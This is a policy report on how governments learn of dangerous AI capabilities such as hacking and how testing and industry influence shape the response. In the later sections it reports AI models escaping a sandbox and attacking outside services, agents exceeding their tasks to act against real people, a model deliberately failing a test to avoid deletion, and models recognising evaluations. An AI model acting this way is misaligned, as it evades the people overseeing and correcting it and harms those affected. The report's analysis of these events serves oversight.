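# How quickly governments recognise dangerous AI capabilities, and how industry influences the controls that follow

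## What is a capability threshold, and how does a government learn that one has been crossed?

Private companies build the most capable AI systems and normally know what those systems can do before any government does. This is unusual for a technology with military uses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the US government funded and helped to develop earlier emerging technologies, whereas companies hold the critical information about advanced AI. Some AI abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone with modest training to make a biological weapon, bear directly on national security. How soon officials notice such abilities and what they do next became urgent questions in Washington in 2026 because of the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos models.

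A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence at the time. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which people judge that an AI system creates a new kind of security risk or advantage. Crossing a threshold is meant to trigger a response. Anthropic (2026) describes its own thresholds as "if-then" commitments, under which stricter safeguards must follow if a model can do a certain thing. Somebody has to choose the level, find a way to measure it and decide whether a particular model has reached it. Companies do this in their safety policies. Legislators have used the amount of computation that goes into a model as a stand-in for ability. Since June 2026 the US government has also had a plan to test for the ability itself.

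### Levels in company policies

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. These policies set capability thresholds, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines as ability levels that "would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations". METR found that eight companies' policies set conditions for halting development and nine set how often models are tested.

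The companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes a High level, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from a Critical level, at which it could create new ones. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main ways a model could cause such harm, then define a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of abilities it would need. Because Google does not run its full assessment continuously, it also sets earlier alert thresholds, intended to warn staff if a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment.

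Testing under these policies can detect a dangerous ability earlier and in more detail than anything a government has, because the people running the tests have access to the model, its history and the staff who built it. But the policies cover only the abilities each company chose to list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the institutions relying on them, and one for the automation of research. It has no threshold for hacking, though OpenAI and Google both have one. A company can also change its thresholds and what it commits to do when one is crossed. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, and it rewrote one threshold in May 2026 and another in July. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research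 centre on AI governance, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, its commitments to delay have depended largely on what its competitors are doing.

### Amounts of training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The EU AI Act, which is in force, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training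 Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. The EU threshold therefore corresponds to about 53,000 such chips running for a week, and the US threshold to ten times as many.

Compute is attractive as a threshold because it is a number that a developer can estimate before training begins. The firm that rents out the chips can also check it without seeing the model. Officials can't test a model's abilities until the model exists, so they can't get such early notice from tests.

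However, compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise ability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. Fine-tuning, one of the main techniques, usually adds only about 1% to the compute count, so a model can become far more capable while its compute figure hardly changes. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might then need only 10^24, which would put the model below both thresholds. None of the compute thresholds that Ansari surveyed addresses this kind of computation.

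Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the European threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI forecast, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Officials can use such a list to decide which models to examine, but they can't tell from it which ones could hack into a power company.

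Heim and Koessler accept most of this. They argue that compute works as a first filter, after which regulators should examine ability directly, and Ansari agrees that compute is still useful as a first filter. European law allows for the second stage. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the rule, the Commission can designate a model based on its abilities, regardless of its compute, including after an alert from a scientific panel. It can also change the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, from the Act's preamble, describes compute as only one relevant approximation of ability and adds that the full range of abilities may become clearer after the model reaches the market.

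### Government tests of ability

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether each model qualifies. Developers may ask for that decision, and may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it creates no licensing requirement.

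Tests of this kind measure the capability officials care about, and agencies can use secret knowledge of real attacks in them. A developer cannot avoid them simply by declining to take part, because the NSA can assess a model without the developer's consent, and the developer may never hear the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). But without cooperation the agency must get access to the model some other way, most simply by waiting for its release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risk. The criteria already cover only hacking, so a model that could design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify.

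Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the scheme works. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September.

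### Why a threshold is a judgement

There is no visible sign when a model reaches a capability threshold. Its abilities grow gradually and tests measure them imperfectly, so someone has to decide when the evidence is enough. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that after several days of testing a model called Astra, the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction. OpenAI's stated position remained uncertain for 25 days, until its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical level.

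A single test score could not have shown whether Astra had crossed a capability threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by human experts, it then broke out of a hardened browser and, in a separate exercise, went from an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system to full control of the machine. OpenAI considered all these results together and released the model on 3 September with extra safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

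A model's hacking ability is easier to judge than its biological capabilities, because an attack either works or fails. Anthropic found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic put the safeguards in place anyway. A company can choose to pay for safeguards when it is unsure of the risk, but Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

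### From ability to control

Between a new ability and a government control lie five steps:

1. The ability exists in a model.
2. The developer finds it.
3. Officials are told, or find out for themselves.
4. They judge how serious it is.
5. They act.

Notice time is the period between the developer finding the capability and responsible officials learning of it. Response time runs from when officials learn of it to the first formal government measure. Neither includes the period before the developer finds the capability, which can be long and may have no clear starting date, because a capability may appear only once somebody gives the model better tools or more time.

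An invented case shows how the weeks add up.

| Date | Event | Weeks since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Training ends. The model can already break into a bank's defended systems, but nobody has tried it. | – |
| 22 March | The developer's testers see it succeed. | 3 |
| 12 April | The company, having repeated the test and consulted its lawyers, briefs officials and gives them access. | 3 |
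| 10 May | Government testers confirm the result, and officials judge it serious. | 4 |
| 31 May | The government limits who may use the model. | 3 |

Notice time here is three weeks and response time is seven, but the ability is 13 weeks old by the time of the first measure. Suppose the company gave officials the full 30 days mentioned in the US order and then released the model to partner firms on 12 May. Officials would have reached their judgement two days before the release and acted 19 days after it. So a review period that is long enough to test a model can still be too short for officials to decide how to respond.

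Some of the delay was justified, because officials acting on 12 April would have restricted a product based on a result that no outsider had repeated. The three weeks before the briefing are harder to defend, and a legal deadline could shorten them. European law has a deadline, but it runs from a different event. Recital 112 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives a developer two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office once a model meets the threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. Under the compute rule, officials in the invented case could have received notice before 1 March that a large model was coming, but the notice would have contained no information about banks.

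### Who does what

Only the developer is sure to be present at the second step. At the third step, the main civilian body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give it access to major new models before and after release, though the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not include every frontier developer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government.

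The fourth step is now mainly the NSA's responsibility, at least for hacking. Its director must consult White House officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, as well as the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in designing the scheme, through the director of NIST.

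CISA can respond by ordering civilian agencies to fix their systems and by helping hospitals or local utilities to obtain defensive tools. The White House can issue orders and settle disagreements between departments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign places or people. CSET has also proposed that a body such as CAISI or BIS receive sensitive findings about new abilities and pass them to the agencies able to respond.

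Wherever officials must use judgement, the companies concerned can try to influence them. Lobbying means trying to persuade legislators and officials through meetings, paid representatives, written comments or draft laws. It is legal and often supplies knowledge that a government lacks. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads to rules that serve the industry at the public's expense. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about what the rules do and who gains from them. GovAI notes, for example, that the companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. This alone does not show whether legislators drew on the best expertise available or let the industry write its own rules.

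## What can government testers see before a model is released?

Government testers in the United States and Britain examine many new models before public release, but only under voluntary agreements with developers. The developer chooses when to hand over a model and which version to supply. Officials' findings therefore depend on what the developer agrees to provide, and on how much of the model's ability testers can draw out in the time they have.

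### The agreements

CAISI's access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models dates from memoranda that the companies signed with it in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could withhold a model without legal penalty.

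CAISI extended the arrangement to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps testers because a public model will often refuse to help with an attack, and a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have carried it out. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

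Neither announcement specifies how many days the testers get, which version a developer must supply or what CAISI may publish. The May announcement gives the number of evaluations but none of the results. The White House's unpublished review framework of August 2026 may contain more detailed terms.

UK AISI has similar access and has published more detail about some of its findings. It was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its AISI trends report. According to the UK government, the institute routinely tests models before and after deployment and passes its findings to the developers, who use them to strengthen safeguards. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their computers.

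The two governments' testers also work with each other. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner. This appears to be CAISI's new name. President Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in late September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

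### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the institute's tests of the model's hacking ability, starting with "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The institute grades these tasks from technical non-expert to expert. For the harder grades, it averaged results over five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, whereas no model could complete one before April 2025.

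Each of these tasks tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to chain many steps together across several machines. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of the ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

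Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, by the usual 95% standard. Even a modest rate is worrying if an attacker can keep trying. At 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed.

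The simulation lacked the active defenders and security tools that real companies often have, and the testers did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. They also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had a way in. It could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system, which is the main question for an official worried about a large bank or a power company. The institute plans to build test networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response. OpenAI later came closer to answering that question by testing Astra on hardened systems.

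Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. The failure revealed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment because it got stuck in the part of the exercise that involved ordinary office computers.

The April failure was also out of date by May, when the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version took over the company network in six of ten attempts and solved Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to The Decoder, no other model had passed Cooling Tower. The rise from three successes to six on the company network could be luck, given the small samples. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a change, because one success is enough to prove that a model can do something. Officials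 still relying on the April result would have been wrong about a model of the same name.

Some people doubted that Mythos was as exceptional as Anthropic suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. In UK AISI's tests in May, the newer version of Mythos did better than GPT-5.5. Such comparisons are a strong reason to have a government tester, which can run rival companies' models through the same exercises and has no product to sell.

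### Abilities that appear during internal use

Internal use is a developer's use of its own model before or without releasing it. Staff may rely on a new model for programming and research long before any outsider sees it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, notes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

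Testing only the final version of a model can miss earlier dangers, as an incident in July 2026 showed. The think tank Institute for Progress recounts in its 2026 report on automated AI research that several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment meant to contain them. They took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. UK AISI likewise wrote in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

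CAISI has tested some unreleased models, so officials have some knowledge of internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a precedent for broader access, a pilot between 16 February and 16 March 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Four competing companies therefore found such access acceptable, at least for a short exercise with a private organisation.

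Outsiders can't easily measure how far internal models are ahead of public ones. IFP lists the gap in their test scores among the information that companies have almost no legal duty to publish. It also warns that automated research could widen the gap. In the most worrying case it considers, jumps as large as the one to Mythos would come every week or even every day. By the end of a 30-day review, the developer would then have surpassed the model under review several times. IFP does not predict this, and is uncertain how much automation will speed up progress.

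### What a poor score leaves open

A model seems weaker than it is unless testers give it good tools, enough attempts and enough computing time. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, and expected further gains beyond it. The average of 22 steps is therefore best read as a minimum. A foreign intelligence service with a larger budget might get better performance from the same model.

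More realistic tests carry their own risks. UK AISI gave AI agents internet access during a hacking evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026, it reported that some agents had gone well beyond their task and used this access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work. The pause was in effect on 3 September, when OpenAI released Astra, the model that had met OpenAI's Critical level for hacking.

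Models also increasingly recognise tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless to testers and then act differently in use.

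Earlier results suggest that this awareness can be hard to spot. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly recognised evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. These figures and the 96% measure different things, so they don't form a single trend.

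A model might deliberately fail a test for dangerous abilities. IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. A model can't fake success in the same way, because it can only take over a simulated network if it has the skill to do so. Officials can therefore trust a test that finds a dangerous ability more than one that doesn't. A few successful attacks may be good grounds to restrict a model, but officials would need far more evidence before they could call it safe.

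### Access by consent

Wasil and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies shared their internal models with government testers only voluntarily, and thought it plausible that the testers would not get the access they needed. Since then CAISI has signed more agreements, but the US review scheme is still voluntary. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident.

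UK AISI works in the same way. It said in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute to shared standards instead. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. Because the institute depends on companies' goodwill, it has a reason to avoid antagonising them, but the detailed scores it published for Mythos Preview suggest it can still report uncomfortable results.

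The voluntary approach has produced dozens of US evaluations and given testers access to models without their safeguards. But a developer can refuse access, or offer less time or an older version, just when its newest model is most worrying.

### Interviews, hotlines and required disclosure

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a government agency regularly interview staff at the top three to five AI developers, perhaps every month, because researchers at these companies are often the first to notice a new ability or an early warning sign. Officials could then learn about dangerous abilities before a formal test, while a model was still in training. However, the interviews would work only if employees felt free to speak. The paper quotes an open letter from former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who complained that confidentiality agreements stopped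 them from voicing their concerns.

The same paper proposed a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency and knew whom to alert. In one of its invented scenarios, employees see a danger coming but don't know whom in government to contact, or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper also proposed resident inspectors, modelled on those in nuclear safety, who would work inside the companies with privileged access to security-relevant information. An inspector could follow a model through training and internal use, and check whether the company's own tests were good enough.

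Governments have adopted little of this in the form proposed. The announcements of CAISI's agreements cover testing and research, and the 2026 one adds information-sharing, but neither mentions regular interviews with staff. There has been more progress on whistleblowing. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was still a bill when IFP wrote its report. CSET has called for a secure reporting line to a body such as CAISI or BIS, and suggested that payments might be appropriate to compensate whistleblowers for any damage to their careers.

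Another remedy is to make companies report what they find. Wasil and colleagues pointed out a gap in President Biden's 2023 order: it required developers to share the results of their safety tests but did not require them to run any. IFP discusses two later federal bills that would reach internal models:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports about internal-only models, including any that had shown, unprompted, that they could materially speed up or automate AI research.
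- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use.

Either bill could shorten notice time considerably, but neither had become law when IFP described them.

CSET notes that the government might want to keep a new AI ability secret for a while so that officials have time to respond. But it also sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive findings, since secrecy would stop people outside government from responding and could cause mistrust abroad. IFP generally favours public disclosure, except for particularly sensitive details. It would legally require companies to disclose information about risk management, but let them decide whether to publish scientific measurements.

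IFP's report was partly a response to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. The report recommends that CAISI place staff inside the companies to follow their main research projects and how they use models internally. CAISI would have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, at least $84 million a year and, under an earlier IFP plan, 184 staff. The proposal resembles the resident inspectors of 2024, but IFP would also let CAISI pay companies to carry out priority safety work. That could make the plan easier for companies to accept, but CAISI would then have to judge work it was helping to fund.

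### Outside assessors inside the companies

The companies have come closest to having resident inspectors, but they use private assessors rather than officials. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic had kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

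METR published its first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Government testers might not otherwise get this information about internal use, and it became public within weeks. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

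OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at training and internal use as well as formal tests, and may publicly describe the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

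Critics compared these terms with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and could not read the company's internal messages. Only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

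None of these assessors is a government official, and their work only partly overlaps with what officials need to know. Apollo Research and Transluce are studying whether OpenAI's models behave as intended, while the US review scheme focuses on how well a model can hack. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors act for a regulator. Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR had acknowledged the social ties. An outside team can still publish findings that worry people. NPR reported that METR's November report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds stronger AI on its own. But officials who have only the published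 version can't see the evidence redacted from it.

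## How quickly have officials reacted to past jumps in capability?

US officials have learned of dangerous AI capabilities much faster than they have acted on them. The quickest case was Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Senior officials knew about the model's hacking ability at most 33 days after Anthropic found it, and President Trump signed the first formal measure at least 65 days after that. The response to ChatGPT took 11 months. Two developments in 2025, one involving biological weapons and the other AI-run espionage, led to no formal measure of their own.

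### ChatGPT, biological safeguards and an espionage campaign

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone could open an account and try it, so officials didn't need a briefing. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies. President Biden signed a formal measure, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, 334 days after ChatGPT's release.

ChatGPT is only loosely comparable to the other episodes, because OpenAI's launch announcement presented a chatbot and reported no ability to hack or help make weapons. The executive order responded to broad alarm about how fast AI was improving, which grew when OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. The 334 days between ChatGPT's launch and the order therefore measure how long the government took to respond to a general, publicly visible change.

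The biological case has no clear starting date. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against biological misuse with Claude Opus 4, according to its announcement. OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, according to its system card. Both companies called this a precaution, taken without proof that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon. No formal US measure aimed at this ability followed. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and government testing of frontier models, but its recommendations were not binding. Officials had some reason to wait, because the evidence was ambiguous and the companies had already acted.

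The third episode began with a real attack. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. It also worked with the authorities during those days, according to Anthropic's own report.

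Officials knew about the campaign within about ten days of Anthropic discovering it. But the attackers were already at work when Anthropic caught them, and their targets included government agencies. They had used Anthropic's commercial product, and the company discovered what the product could do by watching them misuse it. The account of how much the AI did unaided comes from Anthropic, which could see how the group used its tool. No formal US measure specific to the campaign followed.

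### Mythos Preview before the announcement

Early training results suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, describes a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. This was Anthropic's first such review, meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Internal use began on 24 February.

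Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who tests whether hackers could exploit the company's models, tried Mythos in February and was staggered by what it could do, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, which carries the opening of a Bloomberg feature. Anthropic therefore discovered the ability between about 24 and 28 February.

The public first heard of Mythos by accident. On 26 March, Nolan reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of the model in an unsecured data store, which the company blamed on human error. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in hacking and predicted a wave of models that could exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them. The company confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing the model. Some private firms therefore had access to Mythos before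 the earliest dated public report that officials knew about it.

That report came on 29 March, when Axios wrote that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Counting from 24 February, this gives a notice time of at most 33 days. It may be lower, because Axios did not say when the warnings had begun. The leak three days earlier may also have led Anthropic to warn officials sooner.

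Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms a week before Mythos came out, according to Varghese (2026), in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*, a Reuters story citing CNBC. They asked how secure AI models were and how to respond to cyberattacks. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places Vance's call later in April, but CNBC had reported the call by 10 April, so the earlier timing is right unless there were two calls. TheWrap adds that Vance, who had championed AI deregulation, had grown more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos.

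Anthropic also briefed staff at CISA and CAISI on the model's offensive and defensive uses before the release, according to an unnamed company official quoted in Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, a reprinted Bloomberg report. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed on the record that the company had told the administration about Mythos, as Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported. According to the system card, government organisations were among the outsiders who tested the model, and Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment, so officials did not have to rely entirely on the company's description. The card does not give the length of time they had to test it.

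The most senior US officials had at least nine days' warning before the official announcement. Anthropic's published safety reports gave readers no warning, because the latest one covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said that it would not offer the model to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited the model's use to cybersecurity. The aim was to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before models of similar ability became common.

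The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* lists the named partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations that run critical infrastructure also received access. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source software projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model* reports that participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out, and that Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

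Anthropic said that Mythos had already found thousands of "zero-day" flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Cyber Daily reported that about 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired in mid-April. This was the practical argument for restricting access, because anyone with the model could have looked for the same flaws before they were repaired.

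No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. According to the system card, the decision did not come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking.

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the aim was to make sure banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The officials also urged the banks to use Mythos to search their systems for weaknesses. They acted very quickly, though it helped that many of the executives were already in Washington for another event.

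### How the news reached the agencies

Most federal agencies heard later than the bankers. On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed technology and cybersecurity chiefs across the cabinet departments. He wrote that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, was preparing safeguards that might let them use a modified version of Mythos. He told them to expect more information "in the coming weeks", according to Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. An OMB spokesperson then played down the email, saying the office was not planning any policy change to give agencies access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

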